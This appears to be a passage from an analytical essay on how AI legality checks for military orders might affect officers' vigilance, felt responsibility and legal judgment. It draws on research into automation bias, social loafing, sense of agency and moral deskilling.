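Prescription-checking software is probably the closest thing to a legality check that has been tested for omission errors. In both cases, a professional writes an instruction that could kill someone, and a program compares it with a set of rules and warns of any conflict. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe. They told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the drug reference built into the system.

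The students missed 49% of the unsafe prescriptions when they had no software check, 8% when the software correctly raised an alert, and 78% when it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no significant difference.

On these figures, the software would reduce total errors if it caught more than about 41% of unsafe prescriptions, assuming students behaved the same way whatever its accuracy. Most useful products would probably exceed that. But the mix of errors would change, and most of the patients still harmed would be those the software had failed to warn about.

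The experiment cannot separate the effect of silence from the effect of the false alert. Students who had just dealt with an alert may have assumed that the software had found whatever was wrong. An officer could make the same assumption about an order if the check raised a trivial concern about one paragraph and missed a serious violation in another. Separately, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information needed to verify a prescription when they had such software. When the software was wrong, those who verified less made more errors.

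Students followed false alerts much more readily than the mammogram readers followed false marks. They left out the safe medicine in 64% of the cases where the software wrongly warned against it. This is probably because the students had watched a video of the alerts working correctly and had little chance to learn otherwise, while the readers had seen hundreds of false marks. Officers might therefore be too cautious when a legality check is new, and only later learn to ignore it.

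Both medical examples involve older, simpler software than the language models now on military networks. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. A fluent written explanation may be harder to doubt than a mark on an image, but it also gives an officer some reasoning to examine, which the absence of a flag does not.

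### Rare violations and rare failures

People miss rare things even without software to rely on. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looking for rare targets examine fewer objects, decide more quickly that no target is present, and need more evidence before reporting one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same weakness, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

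A legality check would make violations even rarer among the orders it does not flag. In the invented example, about one in 9,800 unflagged orders is unlawful, compared with one in 1,000 of all orders. If officers' attention depends on how often they find something, they will read unflagged orders less closely even if they have no opinion about the software. The effect may not be large, because reading an order for legal problems is different from searching an image for a few seconds, and most officers already see so few unlawful orders that they may not notice a further drop.

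The software's failures are a second rare event. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera of experiments on automation bias, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The finding is narrower, since it compares steady accuracy with changing accuracy. Perhaps people stay alert when they see an aid fail now and then. Officers would rarely see a legality check fail, and if nobody discovers the violations it misses, it will seem to have been right every time.

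### Cadets at West Point

The same article by Kahn and colleagues contains what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. To keep the groups comparable, they compared the cadets only with civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These 702 civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study, which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022.

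Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they saw the aircraft for seven or ten seconds. They gave a first answer, and then in most rounds received a recommendation, which they could accept or ignore. The adviser was either an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

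The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. These figures understate the bias because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

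According to the article, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, so cadets showed as much algorithm aversion as civilians. Only about half of the advice was correct, so that figure would mean participants rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so the 45% seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

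The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. In the experiment, the advisers described this way were no more accurate than the others, so the cadets were responding to a label. Kahn and colleagues see the extra switching as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life, where tested systems tend to be better. A contractor's claim that its legality check had been extensively tested might have the same effect on officers.

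Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study cannot show this. The civilian data date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part three years later. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Civilians who were guessing had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but a score from five rounds is a rough measure of skill.

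A more serious limitation for legality checks is that the study could not measure omission errors. When participants received no recommendation, they could not revise their answer, so the researchers could not see how silence affected them. The design also required everyone to judge the aircraft before seeing any advice. An officer who relies on silence may never form that first judgment, and the study could not show how often people would skip it.

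Identifying an aircraft also differs from judging an order. There is a right answer, which the cadet can verify from the aircraft's shape, and no superior is pressing the cadet to agree. Whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians depends on estimates and values, and two competent lawyers may disagree about it. The study is good evidence that young officers don't necessarily follow an AI blindly when they can check its answer, but it provides little evidence about cases in which they can't.

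The other military evidence is mostly about attitudes. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment on trust in AI in the US military and a study of cadets he conducted with Robert Sparrow. They report that the military participants trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of how the armed forces should use and oversee it. Similarly, the West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians were, but more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Such answers are a poor guide to what officers will do, since the pilots who shut down their engines also had sensible views about fire warnings.

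Horowitz and Kahn's larger study suggests that knowledge of AI matters, though a little may not help. They found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially prone to overrate their understanding. A short course on the legality check could therefore make officers more confident in it without making them better at spotting its failures.

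### Patriot and Vincennes

Two well-known military accidents show that people can fail in opposite directions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew made a commission error by firing at it, with very little time to question the classification.

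In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. They doubted their system too much, which was the opposite of the Patriot crew's mistake.

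Telling officers to distrust the machine in general would therefore prepare them poorly for using a legality check. It might make them read unflagged orders more carefully, but it would also give them a reason to dismiss a correct flag, particularly after months of false ones. Officers would need to be sceptical when the check raises no flag and still take flags seriously, which is the reverse of what the mammogram readers had learned to do.

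## How sharing the check with a machine changes felt responsibility

Even a conscientious officer may check orders less carefully if sharing the work with a machine makes the officer feel less responsible. Psychologists have studied three processes that might produce this feeling. They are easy to confuse, and some apply better than others when the work is shared with software.

*Diffusion of responsibility* means feeling less responsible because others share the task or the decision. The idea goes back to experiments that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, in which people who heard a stranger apparently having a seizure were less likely to go for help if they believed that others could hear it too. *Social loafing* is the usual term in psychology for what Sagan called social shirking. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a textbook chapter, describes rope-pulling experiments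 in which people pulled less hard when they merely believed that others were pulling with them, so poor coordination could not explain the drop. Social loafing also occurs in tasks that need attention. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when they had to spot brief flashes on a screen.

People may also have a weaker *sense of agency*, the experience of having caused an outcome, when an order or an intermediary stands between them and the harm.

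Feeling less responsible and working less hard can reinforce each other. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* summarises a study of 140 people in 32 teams, in which diffusion of responsibility helped to explain why members of larger and more scattered teams loafed more. But people can also work less hard without feeling any less responsible, as several of the experiments on checking found.

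### Two people watching one machine

If one officer relies too much on software, an obvious remedy is to add a second officer. Skitka tested this idea in a second flight-simulator experiment for NASA, published with Mosier and Burdick in 2000. In the experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in crews of two. The experimenters told both members of each crew that they were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. The pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot also did two-digit multiplications that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

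Adding a second person made no significant difference. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Neither telling participants that they must verify every instruction nor printing "Verify" beside each one helped significantly.

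Skitka's experiment cannot show why the crews did no better, because it did not record how often each person looked at the gauges and the co-pilots had sums to do. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured how often people checked. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated chemical plant where an automated system diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis they had to click on two readings, so the computer could count their checks. Half of them believed that a partner at the next desk was watching the same system and that only the team's result would count.

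People working alone fully verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner verified 85, about a quarter fewer. Having a partner accounted for about 13% of the variation in how much people verified. Over the 48 minutes, those working alone gradually checked a little more and those with a partner a little less. Two partners together verified 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone, though a real gain could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

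These figures fit the earlier model of an officer and a legality check. To offset this drop in effort, a second checker would have to cover about 47% of the diagnoses that the first one skipped.

Participants with a partner were much less likely to say, correctly, that they alone were responsible for the monitoring, but they did not report feeling significantly less liable for it or less motivated. An army that surveyed its officers about whether a legality check had weakened their sense of responsibility might therefore get reassuring answers even as their own checking declined.

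Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments of this kind. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and the pairs again did no better than individuals. When people who shared the monitoring expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. Loafing in these experiments thus depended less on having a partner than on whether anyone would find out who had done the work.

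### Inspecting what a robot has already checked

The closest experiment to an officer reviewing an order that software has already checked used a factory inspection task. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects. (The robot only moved as if it were inspecting the boards, and the researchers had prepared the marks.) The marks were right for all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter had no mark.

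Among the 42 students in the analysis, those working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects, and those working after the robot found 3.30, a moderate effect (r = 0.29). The result is statistically fragile because the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The students who worked after the robot appeared to work as hard as the other group. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a small clear window across them with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they searched and for how long. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and took about the same time. They also rated their effort and how responsible they felt similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If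 officers do the same, a log could show that they opened every annex to an order, but not whether they read the annexes carefully.

It isn't clear that this was social loafing. The students had watched the robot get everything right for most of the session, and may have learned to trust its marks. The experiment had no group that received the same marks from an ordinary computer program, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, each student and robot together found about 94 of the 96 defects, or 98%, compared with roughly 80% for students working alone.

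Other results are mixed. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Performance did not differ between these conditions, although people tended to report less effort with the robot. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports a similar inspection task with partners whom participants believed to be human. Some participants saw marks from a first inspector who had been highly reliable until the last part of the session, when nine targets were left unmarked. They found an average of 3.05 of the nine, and people working alone found 3.21, a difference well within chance. Pairs found 6.06. In another experiment, second inspectors saw no marks, and neither partner loafed. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for individuals.

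The reason people loaf in one experiment and not in another is uncertain, but Cymek's review of earlier work offers some clues. In one study, people checking a document for errors spent less time on it and missed more when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the earlier reviewer was less reliable. Checking a document is more like reading an order than searching for scratches is. In another study, second inspectors cut their checking considerably when they had other tasks to do at the same time. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain why the effect was so much larger there than in the 2024 experiment. Officers planning strikes are usually busy and will probably hear that the software is reliable, so both clues suggest that they would slacken more than people in a quiet laboratory.

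### Orders and the sense of agency

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and many continued to the highest level. Milgram later argued that people who obey come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. This is hard to test by asking them because, as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out, what people say about their own agency may reflect what they think the experimenter wants to hear. Milgram's volunteers also had an obvious reason to blame the person who gave the orders.

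Some researchers therefore use an indirect measure based on how people perceive time. A participant presses a button and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. *The psychology of volition* explains that people experience the press as slightly later than it was and the tone as slightly earlier, so the two seem closer together. If a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move instead, the movement and the tone seem further apart. Psychologists call the apparent shortening of the interval *intentional binding* and take it as a sign that people feel they caused the tone.

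*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) applied this measure to both the people who give orders and the people who follow them. Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the commander coerced the agent into giving the victim painful shocks. Agents showed a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. Commanders' sense of agency also fell when they used coercion, so the feeling of having caused the shock did not shift from the agent to the commander.

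Military experience may change these reactions. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) studied junior cadets, senior cadets and privates, who could shock a victim for money either by choice or on the experimenter's orders. Working in a strict hierarchy appeared to weaken the sense of agency even when people chose freely, but trained officers showed a stronger one. That is encouraging for legality checks, since officers would use them. However, the study compared different people at one point in time, so those who stay long enough to become senior cadets may have differed from the start.

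In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants either commanded a shock or passed on the command, and either a human or a robot delivered it. Participants' sense of agency did not differ between the two roles, or between the human and the robot. This null result counts against the idea that having a machine in the chain instead of a human necessarily makes people feel less responsible. But the robot carried out the harmful act, whereas a legality check only assesses the act beforehand.

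Critics doubt that binding measures agency. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* reviews evidence that it occurs whenever people perceive one event as causing another, even when researchers control for agency and intention. It may instead reflect how predictable the tone was or how closely people paid attention. If so, a person under orders might show weaker binding because the situation was distracting, yet feel no less guilty. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) offer some support for the measure in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. The more they automated a task, the weaker binding became and the less control people said they had.

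Even if the measure is sound, it is weak evidence about an officer's conscience. It works when an effect follows an action within a fraction of a second, but hours may pass between an order and a strike. People can also feel in full control of an act without blaming themselves for it, as a soldier might when willingly firing on a target that a superior has described as lawful.

### Does a legality check count as another person?

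Social loafing probably carries over to a legality check more easily than the other processes. It requires another contributor whose work seems good enough to make one's own less necessary. Software can fill that role, and the robot study is weak evidence that it does.

Diffusion of responsibility is more doubtful. A bystander can leave an emergency to others because any of them could call for help. A legality check can raise a flag, so it could in a sense call for help, and an officer might wait for it to do so. But other bystanders are also people who will share the guilt if nobody acts. A machine cannot, so the officer would have to think of the guilt as belonging to the engineers who built it or the headquarters that approved it, who are much further away than the next person in the room. (How outsiders divide the blame afterwards is a separate question, and their answer need not match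 what the officer feels.)

The agency experiments least resemble a legality check, because in them someone either gave an order that removed the participant's choice or carried out an act on the participant's behalf. With a check that only advises, the officer can still refuse, and the same subordinates carry out any attack that goes ahead. An officer who issues orders already acts through other people, so Caspar and colleagues' results suggest that he or she may have lost some sense of agency before any software is introduced. The risk to felt responsibility would grow if headquarters expected officers to proceed whenever no flag appeared, because the absence of a flag would then work rather like an order. It would also grow if the system decided which attacks could proceed, since Berberian and colleagues found that the sense of control fell as the machine took over more of the task.

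In recent experiments, people listened to AI advisers about moral choices about as much as they listened to human ones. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a command-and-control exercise, 41 with a talking robot as their assistant and 21 with a human. The cadets then considered a war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They chose one of five options, received a written recommendation from their assistant to minimise total deaths, and chose again. Following that advice fully meant sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers.

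Thirty of the cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human assistant, almost the same proportion. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended where they had started. Everyone received advice, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. Wolff likewise found in a dissertation on moral advice that AI and human advisers had comparable influence, both in dilemmas about sacrificing lives and in everyday decisions.

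Influence differs from felt responsibility, though. A cadet who changes an answer on a robot's advice may feel fully responsible for the new one, and a cadet who ignores the advice may still feel relieved not to have considered the problem alone. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring both influence and felt responsibility. Cadets playing drone operators decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The researchers examined how an AI's "moral behavior" affected the cadets' decisions and sense of agency.

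The editorial *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) cites that study, along with two others from 2025 and the 2012 work on automation, as evidence that autonomous systems can shift responsibility. It gives no effect sizes, and Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino all worked on the 2025 studies, so independent replication would be valuable. An AI that helps decide whether to attack also has a different role from one that comments on whether the attack is legal. An experiment on legality checks would need to compare officers who receive no flag from software with officers who receive no objection from a human lawyer, and with officers who have no second opinion. It would also need to measure how carefully they read the order as well as how responsible they say they feel.

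### A flag addressed to one officer

A legality check could also make an officer feel more responsible. Until the software flags an order, the officer is one of several people who might notice a problem with it, and each may leave it to the others. A flag addressed to the officer by name makes it clear whose job it is to respond, and a record of its delivery makes it hard to plead ignorance later.

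Research on shared monitoring gives this argument some support. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, loafing disappeared when people expected feedback on their own work. In the 2024 experiment, inspectors who knew a second person would see their marks spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Holding people accountable does not always improve their performance. In simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that the accountability demands they imposed on pilots had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots in a simulator already know that someone is watching. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load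 responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors, with the association even clearer for commission errors.

Neither finding shows that a feeling of responsibility caused the better checking. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check carefully. The students also answered the questions after their flights, so they may have been trying to make sense of what they had done. If the feeling does matter, putting an officer's name on a flag may achieve little unless the officer also accepts responsibility for the decision.

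If the system sends a flag to the commander, the lawyer and the operations officer at the same time, each has a reason to assume that another will deal with it.

A flag can make officers feel more responsible only for the orders that the software flags. Officers who are used to treating an order as their problem only once it is flagged might feel less responsible when reading unflagged orders than they did before the software arrived.

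## Whether officers lose the skill and habit of legal judgment

Officers who read orders less closely because software also checks them could go back to reading carefully if the software were removed, provided they still knew how. They could lose that ability through *moral deskilling*, in which people get worse at judging right and wrong in a practice because they stop exercising that judgment. The loss would build up over years, so an afternoon's experiment could not detect it.

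### Judgment as a practised skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives the fullest account of how this might happen in armed forces. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) follows Aristotle in treating virtues as habits that people acquire through practice. People become honest by telling the truth, at first by copying someone who is already honest. With practice they learn whom to tell, when and in what way. Aristotle called the practical wisdom behind such choices *phronesis*. A person with moral skill may still see what is right and not do it, but without the skill even someone who wants to do right will often fail.

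Vallor worries that automated weapons will take over decisions about whom to attack, when, and with how much force. Soldiers who no longer make these decisions won't learn to make them well, and will then be poor supervisors of the machines that do. Her example is software that detects a cyberattack and asks a human to approve a counterattack. To overrule it sensibly, the supervisor needs long practice in similar decisions, including making mistakes and being corrected by experts. Nobody gets that practice if the software handles every attack.

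A legality check takes away less, because the officer still chooses the target and issues the order. But officers may stop looking for legal problems. Those who reread only flagged orders would practise judging problems the software had pointed out, but not noticing problems themselves, which they need to do when the check misses something.

The argument from practice fits some legal judgments better than others. Few officers ever receive a manifestly unlawful order, so their ability to recognise one can't depend much on repetition. Planning staff regularly judge whether they have verified a target well enough and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. But they may never learn how many civilians a strike killed, and Vallor's account of expertise requires feedback as well as repetition. The skill that a legality check might erode may therefore already be weaker than the argument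 assumes.

Commanders also handed over much of this work to military lawyers long before AI. Vallor accepts that an army could cause deskilling without machines, by using legalistic templates and decision trees. But when a commander asks a lawyer, the lawyer gets the practice, so the army still has someone with the skill. If software took over the routine reviews on which junior lawyers learn, both commanders and lawyers could lose it.

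Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, extend the argument from weapons to advisory software in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They point out that people form habits whether or not they mean to, so officers who repeatedly defer to a system are training themselves to defer. They think this can happen even when the system makes decisions more accurate. They use *akrasia*, Aristotle's word for weakness of will, to describe the temptation to take the quick answer even though doing so weakens one's judgment over the long term. But they favour using AI, and add that an officer who routinely ignores a helpful tool lacks prudence.

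Ringquist and Thompson's main example is Israeli targeting in Gaza, where staff reportedly treated AI output as a recommendation to strike within 20 seconds or less. This claim comes largely from press reports and is disputed. If it is accurate, the staff had a formal say over each target but almost no time to exercise or improve their judgment. Ringquist and Thompson decline to say whether the officers involved lost any skill, and offer no measurements of their own.

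*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the Journal of Military Ethics, questions whether deskilling is the right concept for analysing autonomous weapons and objects that the debate treats "the warrior" and "the soldier" as the same figure. The distinction could matter for legality checks, because an army could tolerate some loss of individual judgment if soldiers behave lawfully mainly because of discipline, clear rules and supervision, but not if lawful conduct depends on personal character.

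### When the loss would show

While the check is working, officers who have lost some skill may still let through fewer unlawful orders than their predecessors did without it. In the earlier model, suppose again that officers catch 80% of unlawful orders themselves when they have no check and 50% when they have one. After some years of relying on the check, suppose these figures fall to 60% and 30%. The check's chance of catching an unlawful order that the officer has missed is again m. All the numbers are invented.

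| Unlawful orders that get through | Check with m = 0.9 | Check with m = 0.6 | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers with their original skill | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Officers after years of reliance | 7% | 28% | 40% |

With the better check, the loss of skill is hard to see until the check fails, and officers then miss twice as many unlawful orders as they did before the army bought it. The weaker check makes no difference at first, but after some years the army does worse with it than it did before. A trial in the first year would not reveal this decline, because the officers would have learned to judge orders without software.

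Deskilling alone may not be a decisive objection. In the model, with the better check, total misses would exceed the original 20% only if the system were unavailable for about two orders in five. The table may also overstate the harm, since some of the violations that deskilled officers miss will be easy ones, which software catches more often. But system failures would not be spread evenly, because an enemy that jams communications will do so during heavy fighting, when officers have little time and many targets. Ringquist and Thompson also warn that staffs will sometimes have to plan without AI.

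### What doctors' skills show

The experiments on mammograms and prescriptions measured reliance on software, not loss of skill. A mammogram reader who misses a cancer that the software didn't mark might still find it an hour later when working unaided. To detect deskilling, researchers have to take the software away and test whether people do worse than they did before they had it.

Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, cites a study that, by her summary, found that using AI support made doctors worse at detecting cancer. She also cites evidence that people who rely more on automated support lose knowledge and become less confident in deciding for themselves. She infers from this that commanders who repeatedly follow AI recommendations could gradually lose the ability to make complex assessments.

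The inference from doctors to officers is reasonable, but the two tasks differ considerably. Detecting cancer depends heavily on noticing something in an image, and a later diagnosis can show whether the doctor was right. Legal judgment depends more on weighing reasons. People may keep that ability longer, or they may lose it without anybody noticing, because competent lawyers disagree about the answer. Doctors also see far more cancers than officers see unlawful orders.

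People who perform worse after an aid is removed may no longer be able to recognise the problem, in which case they need retraining. Or they may still recognise it when asked but have lost the habit of looking, which needs a different remedy. To tell which has happened with legality checks, researchers could give officers an order containing a violation, without the software, and see who objected. They could then ask the others whether the paragraph containing the violation was lawful. Those who answered correctly would have kept the skill but lost the habit.

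### Proportionality and the pull of numbers

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Nobody can calculate the answer, because the law provides no formula for weighing a child's life against a destroyed radar. The standard is what a reasonable commander would conclude in good faith from the information available.

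Dorsey argues that armed forces have nonetheless moved towards treating proportionality as a calculation, and that AI will strengthen this tendency. She traces the tendency to the Vietnam War, when the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System measured progress in pacifying villages with numbers that staff could distort. Her most relevant example is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which an American commander needed a higher headquarters to approve a strike. The cut-off was sometimes zero, and reportedly as high as 30 in some operations. The Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018.

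The cut-off set the point at which commanders had to ask somebody more senior, not the number of deaths the law allowed. Dorsey's concern is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's later judgments to stay close to an initial number. A commander with a cut-off of ten may come to regard a strike expected to kill four civilians as acceptable without asking what the strike will achieve. The commander may also overlook an earlier legal question, which is whether the deaths could be avoided. If waiting an hour would spare all four civilians with no military disadvantage, a commander who strikes without waiting has failed to take a feasible precaution, however valuable the target.

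If a legality check turned proportionality into a score or compared an estimate with a threshold, officers might over time learn what score an order needs and forget how to argue about whether the harm is excessive. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments in military* (2023), the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock concludes that decision-support systems cannot currently make the contextual and value-laden judgments that proportionality requires. If she is right, the absence of a flag is little reason to think an order is proportionate, even if the software is good at finding protected hospitals on a map.

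Numbers can also improve judgment. An estimate of 12 civilian deaths shows a commander the scale of harm that a phrase like "some collateral damage" would hide. A cut-off doesn't have to encourage carelessness either. When it was set at zero, commanders had to seek senior approval for any strike expected to kill a civilian. Dorsey accepts that quantitative tools can inform a commander's judgment. A verdict on whether a strike is lawful is more dangerous than an estimate, because an officer still has to weigh an estimate against the expected military advantage.

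### Whether a blocked violation counts as compliance

Lost skill matters mainly because it may lead to more violations, but another objection would hold even if machines prevented every violation. Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* considers weapons that refuse a command, for instance because many civilians are near the target. Many people see this ability as a safeguard, and Amnesty International has objected to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order.

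Holland Michel replies that stopping people from breaking the law does not enable them to comply with it. Compliance normally links a person's intention to what the law requires. When a machine refuses the command, it breaks that link, and the person can no longer follow the law deliberately. Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing", neither compliance nor violation. He adds that the person's agency shrinks further as designers tie refusals more closely to legal and moral rules. He accepts that the practical results might be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance.

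The argument is convincing for an officer whose unlawful order the machine has just blocked. If the officer orders a strike on a crowded market and the weapon will not fire, the civilians live, but the officer deserves no credit for respecting the law. The argument is less convincing for an officer who never gives such an order. An officer who verifies the target and gives a lawful order has complied with the law, whatever the weapon would have done with an unlawful one, just as a customer with no wish to steal is honest even in a shop that chains down its goods. A safeguard that is always on may make it harder to tell these two kinds of officer apart.

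A flag that the officer can override does not cut the link between intention and law the way a refusal does. If a flag leads an officer to discover that the target is a clinic and choose another, the officer has complied, just as if a lawyer had pointed out the problem. But if the officer cancels the strike without reading the reason, because headquarters dislikes overridden flags, the result is lawful but the officer was following headquarters rather than the law. This comes close to Holland Michel's third thing, even though the officer could have gone ahead with the strike.

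His distinction is most useful for an officer who receives no flag. Such an officer might draft orders quickly, run them through the software and issue whatever comes back without a warning. Most of the orders will be lawful, but the officer is now trying to pass the check rather than to write lawful orders. The difference also matters legally. An officer who made no effort to verify the target has not met the duty under Article 57, even if the target turned out to be military. Running the check may be one feasible step, but it will seldom be the only one.

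### Mercy beyond what the law demands

The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but almost never requires them, and soldiers sometimes spare enemies they could lawfully kill. In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use this to argue against autonomous weapons, even ones that would obey the law better than people do. Their example, made famous by the philosopher Michael Walzer, comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a chance to shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. He didn't fire, partly because a man in that state looked to him like "a fellow-creature" and no longer like a Fascist.

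In a shorter version of the argument, Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as an upper limit on the harm that armies may do. Actual harm can be much lower, because people hold back out of compassion, out of political calculation or for no clear reason. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would close that gap. The person facing it would also lose any hope that somebody might decide not to fire. They accept that very large reductions in suffering could outweigh these objections, and that designers might one day build restraint into the machines.

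They do not think the argument applies to software that only advises. Someone who defers to an AI on whether a target is lawful can still decide to spare it, because that decision is not about legality. They think this holds even if automation bias and pressure make the choice far from free, since armies already hold soldiers responsible for what they do under heavy pressure.

Under that answer, officers remain formally free to choose, but deskilling concerns whether they still use that freedom. A legality check might weaken the habit indirectly. An officer who feels uneasy about a strike may not know whether the unease is legal or moral. If the software raises no concern, the officer may treat both questions as settled and stop thinking. Over many orders, officers could come to ask only whether a strike is allowed, and no longer whether they should carry it out. A record that the software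 had found no legal problem might also make restraint harder to defend to a superior who asks why the target was not struck.

No study appears to have tested this, and the effect could go the other way. Officers who spend less time looking up rules might have more time to ask whether a lawful attack is wise or decent. Much would depend on the wording of the software's result, because "cleared to engage" sounds like an answer to that moral question, while "no legal concern found" leaves it open.

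The same independence that let Orwell hold his fire when the law allowed him to shoot also lets angry or frightened soldiers kill people whom the law protects. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that human emotion can have this effect, so they base their argument on choice itself rather than compassion. This tension is easier to manage for a legality check than for an autonomous weapon, because software can warn against illegal force without ever recommending that an officer use force the law permits.

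### Whether officers might learn from a check

The argument that AI will deskill officers assumes that their judgment is good to begin with. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers are often tired, afraid or angry, and the killings at My Lai did not involve software. Careful people also miss a great deal when they work unaided, as the medical students did without prescription software.

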